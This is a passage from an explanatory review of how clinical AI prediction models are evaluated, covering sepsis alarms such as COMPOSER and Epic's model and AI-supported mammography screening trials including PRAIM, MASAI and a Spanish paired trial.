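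A hospital has 200 such patients, 100 with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones, and has always treated everyone with radiotherapy. A model correctly predicts that 60% of the first group and 40% of the second will be alive after six months. Because radiotherapy has side effects, the hospital decides to give it only to patients with a predicted survival above 50%. But patients with slow-growing tumours would do equally well without it, whereas survival among those with fast-growing tumours falls from 40% to 20% if they are not treated.

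| | Alive at six months when everyone gets treatment | Alive at six months when the hospital follows the model |
|---|---|---|
| 100 patients with slow-growing tumours | 60 | 60 |
| 100 patients with fast-growing tumours | 40 | 20 |
| All 200 patients | 100 | 80 |
| Model's AUROC | 0.60 | 0.71 |

The new policy causes 20 more deaths, yet the AUROC rises because the two groups' outcomes are now further apart. The AUROC can also fall when a model helps patients. Suppose a model identifies 100 people with a 30% risk of a heart attack and 100 with a 10% risk, none of them yet on treatment. If doctors treat the first group and halve its risk, they prevent 15 heart attacks, but the model's AUROC falls from 0.66 to 0.56. A hospital that relied only on the AUROC would keep the harmful model and withdraw the useful one.

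A calibration check would detect a change in both examples, since the model still predicts 40% survival where only 20% of patients now survive, and a 30% risk of heart attack where only 15% now have one. But it can't show whether the change is good or bad. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it, then either it changed no treatments or the changes didn't affect patients' outcomes.

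That finding applies to outcomes that treatment can alter, such as death or a heart attack. Calibration remains a fair test of the model in the sample antibiotic protocol described earlier, because the drug a physician chooses today doesn't change whether the bacteria in today's culture are resistant.

The proofs cover a simple case in which the model uses one yes-or-no feature and the hospital had previously treated everyone or no one. In simulations with ordinary treatment effects, a harmful model's AUROC could rise by more than 0.1. The problem can therefore occur without extreme conditions, but the simulations don't show how often it occurs in real hospitals.

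A harmful rule, once in place, can also hide the evidence against it. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical hospital that denies ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, to anyone with a predicted survival below 10%. If this excludes patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant, more of them die, which seems to confirm the prediction. If ECMO later improves enough to save such patients, the hospital won't find out, because none of them receive it.

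Van Amsterdam and colleagues therefore recommend giving the model to a randomly chosen group of caregivers and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of the other caregivers' patients. Analyzing the model's accuracy cannot replace this comparison.

### Delay, workload and the cost of errors

A prediction can be correct but come too late. Many sepsis models learn to predict when a patient will meet the Sepsis-3 definition of sepsis. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians at three medical centres read descriptions of eight real cases and chose when they would start antibiotics. On average, they chose a time 7 hours before the patient met the definition. A model that gave two hours' notice would count as successful by the usual measure, but its warning would come five hours after the average time these clinicians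 chose.

The paper that lists the second Epic model's inputs reports that each hour of delay before sepsis treatment is associated with a 4% increase in deaths. Staff on a busy ward may suspect sepsis later than people who read a short case. At Wong and colleagues' four sites, the typical correct alarm came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before staff ordered antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test, so the model could have given some of them useful notice.

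Reported accuracy can also hide how much work a model creates. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* points out that many studies count each patient once, although the software calculates a new score many times a day. If any score before the onset of sepsis crosses the cut-off, the patient counts as correctly flagged, even if the alarm came days earlier. At Michigan, about one in eight patients flagged by the second Epic model had sepsis. When Wong and colleagues looked at every score above the cut-off, only one in 35 was followed by sepsis within 12 hours. Silencing repeat alarms for eight hours considerably reduced the number of alarms, but most of the remaining ones were false.

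A higher AUROC doesn't guarantee more reliable alarms. The model's AUROC was 0.92 at MetroHealth and 0.85 in Oregon, but only 20% of flagged patients at MetroHealth had sepsis, compared with 26% in Oregon, where sepsis was more than three times as common.

Overall accuracy also counts every error equally. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients are ill. One model misses 50 of them and raises no false alarms, and another misses 5 and raises 45 false alarms. Both are 95% accurate. If a missed illness is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the first model's errors add up to 450 units of harm and the second's to 90. Net benefit, explained in the section on treatment decisions, accounts for the difference in harm between missed illnesses and false alarms.

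### What tests on stored data are good for

It makes sense to test on stored data first, because this costs little, puts no patient at risk, and is a good way to rule out bad models. The 2021 study that revealed the first Epic model's weakness used records of past stays, and Eniolade needed only 97 patients to show that five kidney disease models would fail in Boston. If a model performs badly on a hospital's own recent patients, there is little reason to try it on future patients.

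Tests on held-out data are more informative when they imitate the intended use. Without running a trial, researchers can test on patients from later years and other hospitals, and can discard predictions made after staff had already acted, as Kamran and colleagues did.

Results on held-out data sometimes predict live performance well. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* (Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a sepsis model combined with a language model that reads the doctors' notes when the sepsis score is close to the cut-off. The system was tested on stored records from late 2023, then run live in two emergency departments at the University of California San Diego for six weeks in 2024. Sensitivity was 72.1% on the stored records and 70.8% live, and the share of alarms that were correct rose from 52.9% to 58.2%. Live performance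 could have been worse, because notes are often incomplete when a model is run.

The conditions were favourable, though, because both tests took place in the same health system, a few months apart. The live group included only 139 patients with sepsis, so the true sensitivity could be about 8 percentage points higher or lower. A hospital elsewhere could check whether the model's results on its own stored data hold up by running a silent trial, in which the model scores live patients but the staff treating them can't see its output.

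## What happened when a sepsis alarm could answer "indeterminate"?

In 2021, researchers at the University of California San Diego published results from testing COMPOSER, the sepsis alarm that can abstain, on past records. They then ran a silent trial, and in December 2022 they began showing COMPOSER's alerts to nurses in the university's two emergency departments.

Gross, Donahue and colleagues (2025) report in *Mortality and antibiotic timing in deep learning-derived surviving sepsis campaign risk groups* that sepsis affects 1.7 million patients in the United States each year and kills more than 350,000 of them. International guidelines recommend antibiotics within one hour if the patient is in shock or probably has sepsis, and within three hours if sepsis is only possible. But the early signs, such as a fast pulse and low blood pressure, also occur with bleeding, heart failure or a clot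 in the lung, and physicians often disagree about how likely sepsis is.

A sepsis alarm that scores every patient every hour can raise many false alarms. At 0.025 false alarms per patient per hour, a 20-bed unit gets one every two hours. Each one takes a nurse's time and may lead to unnecessary antibiotics, and too many cause alarm fatigue. COMPOSER's developers tried to reduce false alarms by having the model give no score when a patient's data look unfamiliar or faulty.

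### How the model recognises unfamiliar data

Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021) describe the method in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"*. Each hour, the model takes these steps:

1. It collects 34 measurements that change, such as heart rate and lactate, and six background facts, such as age. The older a measurement is, the less it counts. The model condenses all this into a short numerical summary of the patient.
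2. It compares the summary with two stored collections of past examples, one from patients with sepsis and one from patients without it. For each collection, it works out what share of the stored examples are at least as unusual as the new patient.
3. If that share is 5% or less in both collections, the model returns "indeterminate". Otherwise it calculates a risk of sepsis.

Suppose each collection holds 1,000 examples. If only 30 of the sepsis examples and 12 of the others are at least as unusual as the patient, the patient gets no score. If 80 of the sepsis examples were that unusual, the patient would get one. The model uses conformal prediction to decide whether to answer, rather than to list the diagnoses that fit, and it abstains if neither answer fits.

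The developers chose past patients for the collections by how many values were missing and how far the model's prediction had been from the truth. They kept the selection that worked best on past cases, with extra weight on not missing sepsis. This makes practical sense, but it means the usual guarantee of conformal prediction doesn't apply. With randomly chosen past patients, the test would reject at most about 5% of similar new patients. The model rejected far more than 5% of cases.

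### Results on stored data

The 2021 study used records of 515,720 patients in the emergency departments and intensive care units of UC San Diego and Emory University in Atlanta. The 376,111 Emory patients were the outside test group. Across more than six million hourly predictions, the model answered "indeterminate" for about 20% of the hours of patients without sepsis and 8% of the hours of patients with it.

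| Share of hours marked indeterminate | Patients without sepsis | Patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 25–28% | 12–14% |
| Emergency departments | 14–16% | 7–10% |

In the typical group of patients, the model returned "indeterminate" at every relevant hour for only 1.1% of those with sepsis, because a patient whose data look odd at 10:00 may look ordinary after new test results at 11:00. An hourly alarm can therefore abstain at much lower risk than a model that reads a scan once.

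The reduction in false alarms is less clear. In Emory's intensive care units, COMPOSER raised 0.043 false alarms per patient per hour, about 85% fewer than the 0.296 raised by an ordinary neural network. But the share of alarms that were correct was similar, at 24.3% for COMPOSER and 23.0% for the ordinary network. If false alarms had fallen by 85% and the model had still caught as many patients, that share should have risen to about two-thirds. The article does not explain the mismatch. The ordinary network also lacked COMPOSER's method for discounting old measurements, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of abstaining.

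In intensive care, COMPOSER raised 0.029 false alarms per patient per hour, compared with 0.132 for the Epic sepsis model then in use at UC San Diego. In the emergency department, where the hospital later introduced COMPOSER, the rates were almost equal, at 0.047 and 0.050. But COMPOSER's alarm there typically came 2.1 hours before the first order for antibiotics, compared with 0.6 hours for the Epic model's.

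Shashikumar and colleagues acknowledged that users would not know how to treat an indeterminate case differently from one with a low score. They suggested sorting these cases by cause, so that the system might recommend more laboratory tests for a patient with many missing values. They also suggested that a hospital track the weekly rate of indeterminate results and retrain the model if the rate changed.

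### Nurses get the alert

*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care and survival* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) reports what happened in live use. The two departments see about 100,000 patients a year. One belongs to a specialist referral hospital and the other to a "safety net" hospital, which treats many patients with little or no insurance. During the silent trial, physicians reviewed the alerts as they arrived, and the developers adjusted the system in response.

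After launch, a nurse who opened the chart of a patient with a high score saw a warning of possible severe sepsis and the main reasons for it. The nurse could choose one of three answers:

- no infection suspected, which silenced the alert for 8 hours;
- sepsis treatment or tests already in progress, which silenced it for 12 hours;
- will notify the physician immediately, which also silenced it for 12 hours and offered a secure chat with the physician.

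The team sent the alerts to nurses because they open charts more often than emergency physicians, who may have 15 to 20 patients at once. Nurses received about 235 alerts a month, fewer than two each. They chose to notify the physician in more than half of cases and closed the chart without answering in about 6%.

The alert appeared only when the score was above the threshold, so the nurse saw nothing whether the result was indeterminate or low. Nobody had to decide what to do about an abstention, whereas clinicians in the Michigan experiment read "the model defers to you". COMPOSER's abstentions filtered out some alarms, and patients without a score got the department's usual care.

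### Did the alarm save lives?

The study compared 5,065 patients who had sepsis in the 23 months before the alarm's launch with 1,152 who had it in the five months after. Boussina and colleagues used the earlier months to model how mortality varied with the season, the number of patients, their age and illnesses, and COVID-19. They then forecast what mortality would have been after launch without the alarm.

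| | Before launch | Forecast without the alarm | Observed after launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Died in hospital | 10.3% | 11.4% | 9.5% |
| Received all recommended early treatment steps | 48.3% | 48.4% | 53.4% |
| Moved to intensive care | 32.6% | 32.5% | 31.8% |

The main result was an observed mortality of 9.5% against a forecast of 11.4%, which corresponds to 22 fewer deaths. More than half of that gap exists because the forecast was 1.1 percentage points above mortality before launch. Observed mortality fell by 0.8 points, which could easily be chance in groups of this size. A higher forecast is reasonable, since the five months were mostly winter, when patients with sepsis tend to do worse. But the result depends on the forecast being right, and the observed rate was only just below the forecast's margin of error, which ran from 9.8% to 13.0%.

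Deaths per day did not fall. About 520 patients with sepsis died in the 705 days before launch and about 109 in the 145 days after, or roughly 0.74 and 0.75 a day. The mortality rate fell because the departments recorded more patients with sepsis, 7.9 a day compared with 7.2. Perhaps winter brought more sepsis and the alarm prevented the extra deaths. However, the study counted patients as having sepsis only if staff had taken a blood culture and given at least four days of antibiotics, so an alarm that led staff to test and treat milder cases would add survivors to the group and lower its mortality rate without saving anyone. Patients' age, chronic illnesses and organ function were similar before and after launch, which makes a large influx of mild cases less likely.

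Mortality fell significantly at the safety-net hospital but not at the referral hospital. The alarm may help more in one kind of hospital, but the difference could also be due to chance, since there were only about 109 deaths across both sites after launch.

Boussina and colleagues suggest that faster antibiotics explain the benefit. They estimate that a typical 80-year-old man would wait 14.5 hours for antibiotics if the nurse answered "no infection suspected" and 7.7 hours if the nurse promised to notify the physician. This fits their explanation, but nurses probably notified physicians about the patients who looked most ill, who would have got antibiotics sooner anyway.

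### What the comparison leaves open

Both departments switched to the alarm on the same day, so no patients were treated without it during the same months. The launch also included training sessions, surveys and frequent feedback for nurses. Boussina and colleagues know of no other sepsis initiative in that period, but the training alone could have made staff more alert to sepsis, and that effect might fade.

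They also did not measure what happened to patients who turned out not to have sepsis. On stored data from the emergency department, only about 20% of COMPOSER's alarms were correct. At that rate, about 190 of the 235 alerts each month concerned patients without sepsis. Some of these patients had other infections and may have benefited, while others may have received antibiotics they did not need. By contrast, *Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow* (2026), a study of the Epic model, set out to estimate the harm from overtreatment as well as from delayed treatment.

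The study also cannot separate the effect of the indeterminate answer from that of the alarm. Any benefit might have been as large with a model that scored everyone, or larger if some of the suppressed alarms would have been correct. To find out, a hospital could randomly assign patients to the same alarm with or without the familiarity check, and compare deaths, missed sepsis and unneeded antibiotics.

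### Reading the notes when the score is in doubt

COMPOSER abstains when a patient's data look unfamiliar, but a patient with familiar data can still have a borderline score. The team's next system, COMPOSER-LLM, mentioned in the previous section, was designed for these cases. A score above 0.75 triggers an alert directly. If the score is between 0.5 and 0.75, a language model, the open Mixtral 8x7B, searches the patient's notes for signs such as confusion, fever or a cough. A separate calculator uses these signs to rank 19 possible conditions, sepsis and 18 that resemble it. For these borderline scores, the system sends an alert only if sepsis is among the top five and the notes suggest a bacterial infection.

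On the stored records, the system found 72% of sepsis cases when the language model extracted signs and the calculator ranked the conditions, but only 34% when the researchers asked the model directly whether a patient had sepsis.

The system ran live for six weeks in a silent trial of 754 patients, 139 of whom had sepsis. Its sensitivity was 70.8%, the same as that of COMPOSER alone, but its positive predictive value was 58.2%, compared with 25.1%. That works out to about 98 correct alerts from each system, with about 70 false alerts from the new system and 290 from COMPOSER alone.

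Shashikumar and colleagues counted alerts in a way that probably makes these figures look better than they should. An alert for a patient with sepsis counted as correct if sepsis was among the top five conditions. An alert for a patient without sepsis counted as false only if sepsis ranked first, although a lower ranking could also trigger an alert. If another 70 patients without sepsis had it ranked second to fifth and got an alert, the positive predictive value would be about 41%. The sensitivity is also probably too high, because the study included only patients whose score exceeded 0.5 at least once. Patients with sepsis whose score never did were left out rather than counted as missed.

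Two physicians from the research team reviewed 50 of the false alarms and agreed that 31 had fired when there was reason to suspect a bacterial infection. *COMPOSER-LLM*, a post about the research, argues that this raises the "effective" positive predictive value above 80%. But for borderline scores, the system sends an alert only if the notes already point to a bacterial infection, so many of these alerts may have repeated what staff had just written down. Because the alerts were hidden, the study can't show whether they would have changed treatment or saved lives.

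### When there is time to wait

The model's score may also help physicians decide how long they can safely look for more information. Gross and colleagues applied COMPOSER and a second model, which predicts shock, to 34,087 emergency patients with suspected sepsis at UC San Diego and UC Irvine. At San Diego, 11,235 patients had only possible sepsis and a low risk of shock. Of these, 1.9% died or moved to hospice care, and this rate was similar whether they got antibiotics within one hour or within three. Patients with probable sepsis did better if they got antibiotics in the first hour, even when shock was unlikely.

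This supports using a low score as a reason to wait for test results before giving antibiotics, but the evidence is observational. Physicians tend to treat the sickest-looking patients first, which can hide a benefit of early treatment. Gross and colleagues adjusted for age, sex, other illnesses and organ function, but physicians see more than these four factors. About 15% of the low-risk group turned out to have sepsis, so waiting is safe only if someone checks on the patient again.

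### Randomised trials of sepsis alarms

COMPOSER does not seem to have had a randomised trial. UC San Diego Health (2026) announced a randomised study in June 2026 in which language models assessed how well physicians had treated severe sepsis and quickly sent them feedback. According to Clinical Trials Arena, the study covered 66 physicians and 301 patients. It concerned the quality of care after someone had recognised sepsis and did not test an alarm.

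Other sepsis alarms have had randomised trials. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (2026), a systematic review, describes one in Thailand and one in the United States. *Clinical Decision Support for Septic Shock in the Emergency Department* (2025) reports one in children. In the largest, summarised by NEJM Journal Watch, 45 hospital wards in Saudi Arabia switched to the alarm at randomly chosen times.

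| Trial | Type of alarm | Patients | Result with the alarm, compared with usual care |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hospital in Thailand | Machine learning | 574 with sepsis | Antibiotics within one hour: 68.4% and 60.1% |
| One US emergency department | Epic's sepsis score, plus a message to a pharmacist | 598 with sepsis | Median time to antibiotics: 2.3 and 3.0 hours |
| Four children's emergency departments | Machine learning | 1,331 with suspected sepsis | Antibiotics and fluids within one hour: 39.0% and 38.9% |
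| 45 Saudi wards | A rule using three vital signs | About 60,000 | Deaths in hospital within 90 days: about 15% lower |

An alarm seems to help when it reaches someone who can act on it and treatment would otherwise be late. More sophisticated models did not consistently get better results. The Saudi alarm used only breathing rate, blood pressure and mental state, and its alerts went to both the nurse and the physician, who had to acknowledge them. The American trial used the Epic score that performed poorly at Michigan, but it also notified a pharmacist. Patients in its alert group spent a median of 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 in the control group. Staff in the children's trial said the alerts were valuable, but treatment was no faster and shock was no less common. In the Thai trial, the median time to antibiotics fell only from 50 to 46 minutes.

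Non-randomised studies give larger effects that are harder to trust. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* describes a study of TREWS, an alarm that monitored more than 590,000 patients at five hospitals. Mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours. But clinicians may respond fastest on quiet shifts or when the diagnosis is obvious, and patients may do better in those cases anyway.

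*An artificial intelligence-powered learning health system to improve sepsis detection* (2026) describes a sepsis programme at Lausanne University Hospital. The study had a stronger design than San Diego's because it also followed wards without the programme. Among patients the algorithm identified as having sepsis, mortality fell in the programme's wards but not in the others. The algorithm classified patients retrospectively, every six hours, to show staff how well they were treating sepsis, so the result reflects the whole programme of care more than an early warning.

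None of these studies compared an alarm that can abstain with one that can't. Columbia University's *Sepsis Electronic Prompting for Timely Intervention and Care for Emergency Department Patients*, a large trial, may soon help to settle who should get the alert. Researchers randomly assigned 25,668 emergency patients to an alert for the nurse, the prescribing clinician, both or neither. The trial is complete, but its results do not yet seem to be public.

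## What happened when AI confidence decided how a mammogram was read?

There is better evidence from breast screening than from sepsis care on what happens when an AI's confidence decides how much human attention a case gets. Researchers have tested this approach on stored mammograms, in routine German screening, and in a Swedish trial that randomly assigned more than 100,000 women.

European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read each mammogram, a practice called double reading. In Germany the two work independently. If either finds something suspicious, they meet with a head radiologist at a consensus conference to decide whether to recall the woman for further tests. Of every 1,000 women in the German study described below, radiologists recalled about 42, took biopsies from about 10 and found cancer in about 6.

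A second reader finds few extra cancers for the work involved. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* cites an analysis of earlier studies in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading, or one more for every 2,300 extra readings. Many countries are short of breast radiologists, and two readers still miss cancers. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the German programme found only about 70% of the cancers in the women it screened between 2011 and 2016.

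### Referral by uncertainty and triage by risk

An AI that scores mammograms can change this system in two ways. One is decision referral, which is selective prediction with two cut-offs. The AI labels an examination normal if the score is very low and suspicious if the score is very high. It does not label the rest, which the radiologist reads as usual.

Under triage by risk score, the AI scores every examination, and those with the highest scores get two readers while the rest get one. The second reading therefore goes to the women most likely to have cancer, who aren't necessarily the ones the AI is unsure about. Decision referral would send an ambiguous mammogram with a middling score to radiologists who get no AI opinion on it, while triage would send it to a single radiologist who could see the score.

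### Decision referral on stored mammograms

Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, tested decision referral on records from the German programme. They had 1.19 million examinations from eight screening sites, covering 2007 to 2020. They built the AI with data from six sites and kept the other two for an outside test, which included 2,793 cancers and 80,058 normal examinations.

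The researchers set the lower cut-off so that 97% of cancers scored above it, and the upper one so that 98% of normal examinations scored below it. They then simulated the combined readings, using the AI's answer where it was confident and the radiologist's original decision everywhere else. The table shows the results at the two outside sites for this pair of cut-offs and two of the others they tried.

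| | Cleared as normal by the AI | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist alone | none | 87.2% | 93.4% |
| AI alone | 91.3% | 84.6% | 91.3% |
| Decision referral, cut-offs at 97% and 98% | 63.0% | 89.8% | 94.3% |
| Decision referral, cut-offs at 95% and 99% | 73.8% | 86.8% | 95.9% |
| Decision referral, cut-offs at 99% and 95% | 44.5% | 93.3% | 91.0% |

The AI was worse than a radiologist over all examinations but better on those where its confidence was high, so the combination did better than either alone. The last two rows show the effects of moving the cut-offs. Clearing more examinations as normal saved more work but eliminated the gain in cancers found, while a more cautious setting found more cancers but would have recalled more healthy women.

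The dataset contained only cancers that double reading had found, so two radiologists would score 100% sensitivity by definition. The 89.8% means that one radiologist with the AI found about nine in ten of those cancers. The simulation also assumed that radiologists would accept every confident answer from the AI. Vara, the company that makes the system, paid for the study.

### PRAIM: the same idea in routine screening

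Vara's product then went into use. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, report the results of PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women at 12 German sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Some of the authors work for Vara. The AI treated examinations in one of three ways:

- It tagged 56.7% as normal in the radiologist's worklist.
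- It marked about 1.5% for a "safety net". The radiologist first read these without help. If the radiologist judged the examination normal, an alert appeared, showed the suspicious area and asked for a second look.
- It showed no prediction for the remaining 42% or so.

The safety net alerts radiologists only after they have made their own decision, which is meant to limit automation bias. In the group read with AI support, the alert appeared 2,233 times. Radiologists changed their minds 1,077 times, leading to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. About one alert in 11 led to a cancer diagnosis, which is a good rate for a warning. Eisemann and colleagues write that these cancers would otherwise have been missed, although the other radiologist might have caught some.

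Contrary to the earlier simulation's assumptions, radiologists rejected about half of the alerts and sent 5% of the examinations tagged normal to a consensus conference. Nobody yet knows how many of the rejected alerts were correct, because a cancer the radiologist dismissed would appear only later.

After adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the AI and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (plausible range 5.7% to 30.8%). The recall rate was about the same, at 37.4 per 1,000 with the AI and 38.3 without it.

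More than half of the extra cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, in which the abnormal cells haven't spread beyond the milk ducts. Detection of these rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000. Detection of invasive cancers rose from 4.8 to 5.2, an increase that could be due to chance. Some in situ cancers would never cause harm, so finding them can lead to unnecessary treatment. Others would have become invasive, and PRAIM's data cannot yet show how many of each it found.

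#### Radiologists chose when to use the AI

PRAIM did not assign women to the AI at random. Radiologists could read each examination in Vara's software or their old software, and a woman was counted in the AI group if at least one of her two readers used Vara's. Radiologists could see in the worklist which examinations the AI had tagged normal before choosing. Some cleared those examinations in the new software, then switched to the old one for the rest. The old software had better zoom, and preparing for a consensus conference was easier when everyone's markings were in the same program.

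The group without AI therefore got more of the suspicious examinations, which contain most of the cancers. The researchers learned of this during data collection and had to change their analysis plan. They estimated the probability that each examination would be read with AI, based on who the two readers were and whether the AI had tagged it normal. They gave the most weight to examinations that were about equally likely to be read with or without AI, a method called overlap weighting.

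If a pair of radiologists used the AI for 90 of 100 examinations tagged normal, each of those 90 gets a weight of 0.1 and each of the other 10 gets a weight of 0.9. The weights in each set add up to 9, so the two sets count equally in the comparison. Examinations from pairs who always or never used the AI get almost no weight, because those pairs have no examinations read the other way to compare them with.

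Before weighting, the AI group had about 8% more cancers detected and 16% more recalls. After weighting, it had 17.6% more cancers detected and slightly fewer recalls. Eisemann and colleagues checked the method on simulated data and tried several alternatives, which gave similar results. When they tested a placebo in place of the AI, the effect nearly vanished, as it should. Still, weighting can balance only what the researchers recorded. Some bias would remain if radiologists switched software for other reasons related to the chance of cancer, such as how an image looked at first glance.

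### MASAI: more readers for higher scores

The Swedish MASAI trial avoided this problem by randomly assigning 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to standard double reading without AI between April 2021 and December 2022. Its AI, Transpara, gave each examination a score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. If the AI failed to produce a score, as happened in 0.8% of cases at first count, the examination got the standard double reading.

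The radiologists saw the score for every examination. For scores of 8 to 10, they could also see marks on suspicious areas after first looking at the images without them. Lång and colleagues designed the trial to use the bias this information creates. They expected radiologists to recall fewer healthy women when they knew cancer was unlikely, and to miss fewer cancers when they knew it was likely. Each radiologist rolled a die to decide which group's examinations to read in a session.

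Their first report, on about 80,000 women, shows how unevenly cancers were spread across the scores in the AI group:

| AI score | Examinations | Readers | Cancers found | Examinations per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | One | 6 | About 5,100 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | One | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | Two | 208 | 14 |

The AI also flagged the riskiest 1% or so, and radiologists in the trial were told to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. They recalled 189 of the 490 women flagged, so they were evidently still using their own judgement. Of the women recalled, 136 had cancer.

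*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the results for all the women. Radiologists found 338 cancers with the AI and 262 without it, or 6.4 and 5.0 per 1,000 women. They made 44% fewer readings with the AI, which would save nearly 1,000 hours if a radiologist reads 50 examinations an hour. Recalls were 8% higher with the AI, but this could be chance. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive and 23 in situ, so invasive cancers made up a larger share of the gain than in PRAIM.

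### Why interval cancers matter more than cancers found

A higher detection rate doesn't prove that screening has improved. The extra cancers may be slow-growing ones that the next round would have caught in time, or that would never have caused harm. MASAI's main outcome was therefore the number of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between two screening rounds (or within two years of a woman's last one) after a screening result read as normal. They tend to be more aggressive than cancers found at screening. Counting them also reveals cancers that every reader and the AI missed, which the detection rate leaves out.

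Lång and colleagues note that only about 20 to 30% of interval cancers show highly suspicious signs on the earlier mammogram when radiologists look back at it. The others were faint, invisible or not yet formed, so better reading can prevent only some interval cancers.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reports the final results. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with the AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the corresponding counts as 82 and 93.

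MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is at most slightly worse than the old one. This design is reasonable here because the AI saves so much work that a hospital might accept a very small loss. Before the trial began, the researchers set the limit at 20% more interval cancers, or about one more for every 2,800 women screened. The AI would pass if the whole confidence interval for the ratio of interval cancer rates lay below 1.20. The upper end was 1.18, so it passed narrowly. By the usual approximation, two more interval cancers in the AI group would have taken the upper end past 1.20.

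The trial found 12% fewer interval cancers with AI, but the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the trial did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers. If the two methods had the same interval cancer rate, chance would produce a gap at least this large in about 41% of such trials. Even so, Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) reported that AI-assisted screening had "achieved" the reduction. Hall's *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (2026) quotes the researchers' caution that the study "was not powered to show superiority". If the true reduction is 12%, a trial would need more than a million women to have a good chance of confirming it.

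The AI group had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 compared with 89), fewer large ones (38 compared with 48) and fewer of the more aggressive subtypes (43 compared with 59). The same caution applies to these differences, because the numbers are small and Gommers and colleagues report them only descriptively.

Sensitivity rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, more than chance would readily explain. But the trial calculated sensitivity as the share of all known cancers that screening found, so each extra cancer found at screening raises it, even one that would never have caused harm. If the AI group had had 93 interval cancers, the same as the other group, its sensitivity would still have been 78%. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening and 11 fewer interval cancers. The next screening rounds should show how many of the other 65 were caught early, because each cancer caught early means one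 fewer to find later.

Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, points out that none of the MASAI trial's three reports measured deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis. The trial also covered one screening round with one AI system and one make of mammography machine, and most of its radiologists were experienced. Because the AI group got the risk scores, the marks and the change in the number of readers together, the trial can't show which of these helped.

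### Leaving low-risk examinations unread

In PRAIM and MASAI, at least one radiologist read every examination. *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (*Nature Medicine*, March 2026), led by Esperanza Elías-Cabot of the Reina Sofía University Hospital in Córdoba, Spain, went further. In its AI strategy, no radiologist read the examinations that the AI rated low-risk, which counted as normal, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support.

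The trial was paired, so all 31,301 women went through both strategies. Two radiologists also read every examination in the standard way, so no woman depended on the AI alone.

| | Standard double reading | AI strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.3 | 7.3 |
| Women recalled | 4.8% | 5.5% |
| Radiologists' workload | | 63.6% lower |

With the AI strategy, cancer detection rose by 15.2% and recalls rose by 14.8%, enough to fail the trial's non-inferiority test for recalls. (Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, reported that recalls passed, but according to the paper's abstract they failed.) The AI strategy found about 31 more cancers and recalled about 220 more women, or seven extra recalls for each extra cancer. Standard reading recalled between seven and eight women for each cancer it found, so the extra recalls were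 about as productive as the usual ones, though a programme still has to decide whether it can handle them.

The Córdoba programme's recall rules may have contributed to the rise. *Impact of real-life use of artificial intelligence as support for human reading*, an earlier study there, reports that the programme has no consensus meeting and recalls a woman if either reader asks for it. If AI marks make each radiologist slightly more suspicious, no meeting reviews the extra recall requests, as one would in the German and Swedish programmes.

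The results also depended on the type of image. With ordinary digital mammography, the AI strategy found 1.6 more cancers per 1,000 women and raised the share of women recalled by 1.3 percentage points. With tomosynthesis, which takes X-rays from several angles to build a layered picture of the breast, neither cancer detection nor recall changed much. The strategy reduced work by a similar amount for both types of image, so programmes that use tomosynthesis may save time without finding more cancers.

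### What each design can show

| Study | How it made the comparison | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leibig and colleagues | Replayed past decisions | Whether the AI beats a radiologist on the cases it is sure of | How radiologists respond to it, or anything about cancers that both readers missed |
| PRAIM | Radiologists chose when to use the AI | What happens in routine use, with 119 radiologists and five makes of machine | Whether the adjustment removed all the bias, or the effect on interval cancers before follow-up ends |
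| MASAI | Random assignment | The effect on interval cancers as well as on cancers found | What happens if nobody reads the low-risk examinations |
| Spanish trial | Both strategies for every woman | Which cancers the AI strategy gains and loses on the same images | How many interval cancers would follow each strategy |

Pairing, in which both strategies are used on the same women, makes a trial much more efficient. The Spanish trial estimated the gain in detection at between about 7% and 24%. MASAI, with more than three times as many women, estimated it at between 9% and 51%, because its two groups also differed by chance in how many women had cancer. But if either strategy in a paired trial finds a cancer, doctors treat it, so the woman can no longer develop an interval cancer that would count against the other strategy. Comparing interval cancers therefore requires giving different women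 different strategies, as MASAI did.

### Cancers in examinations that no human read

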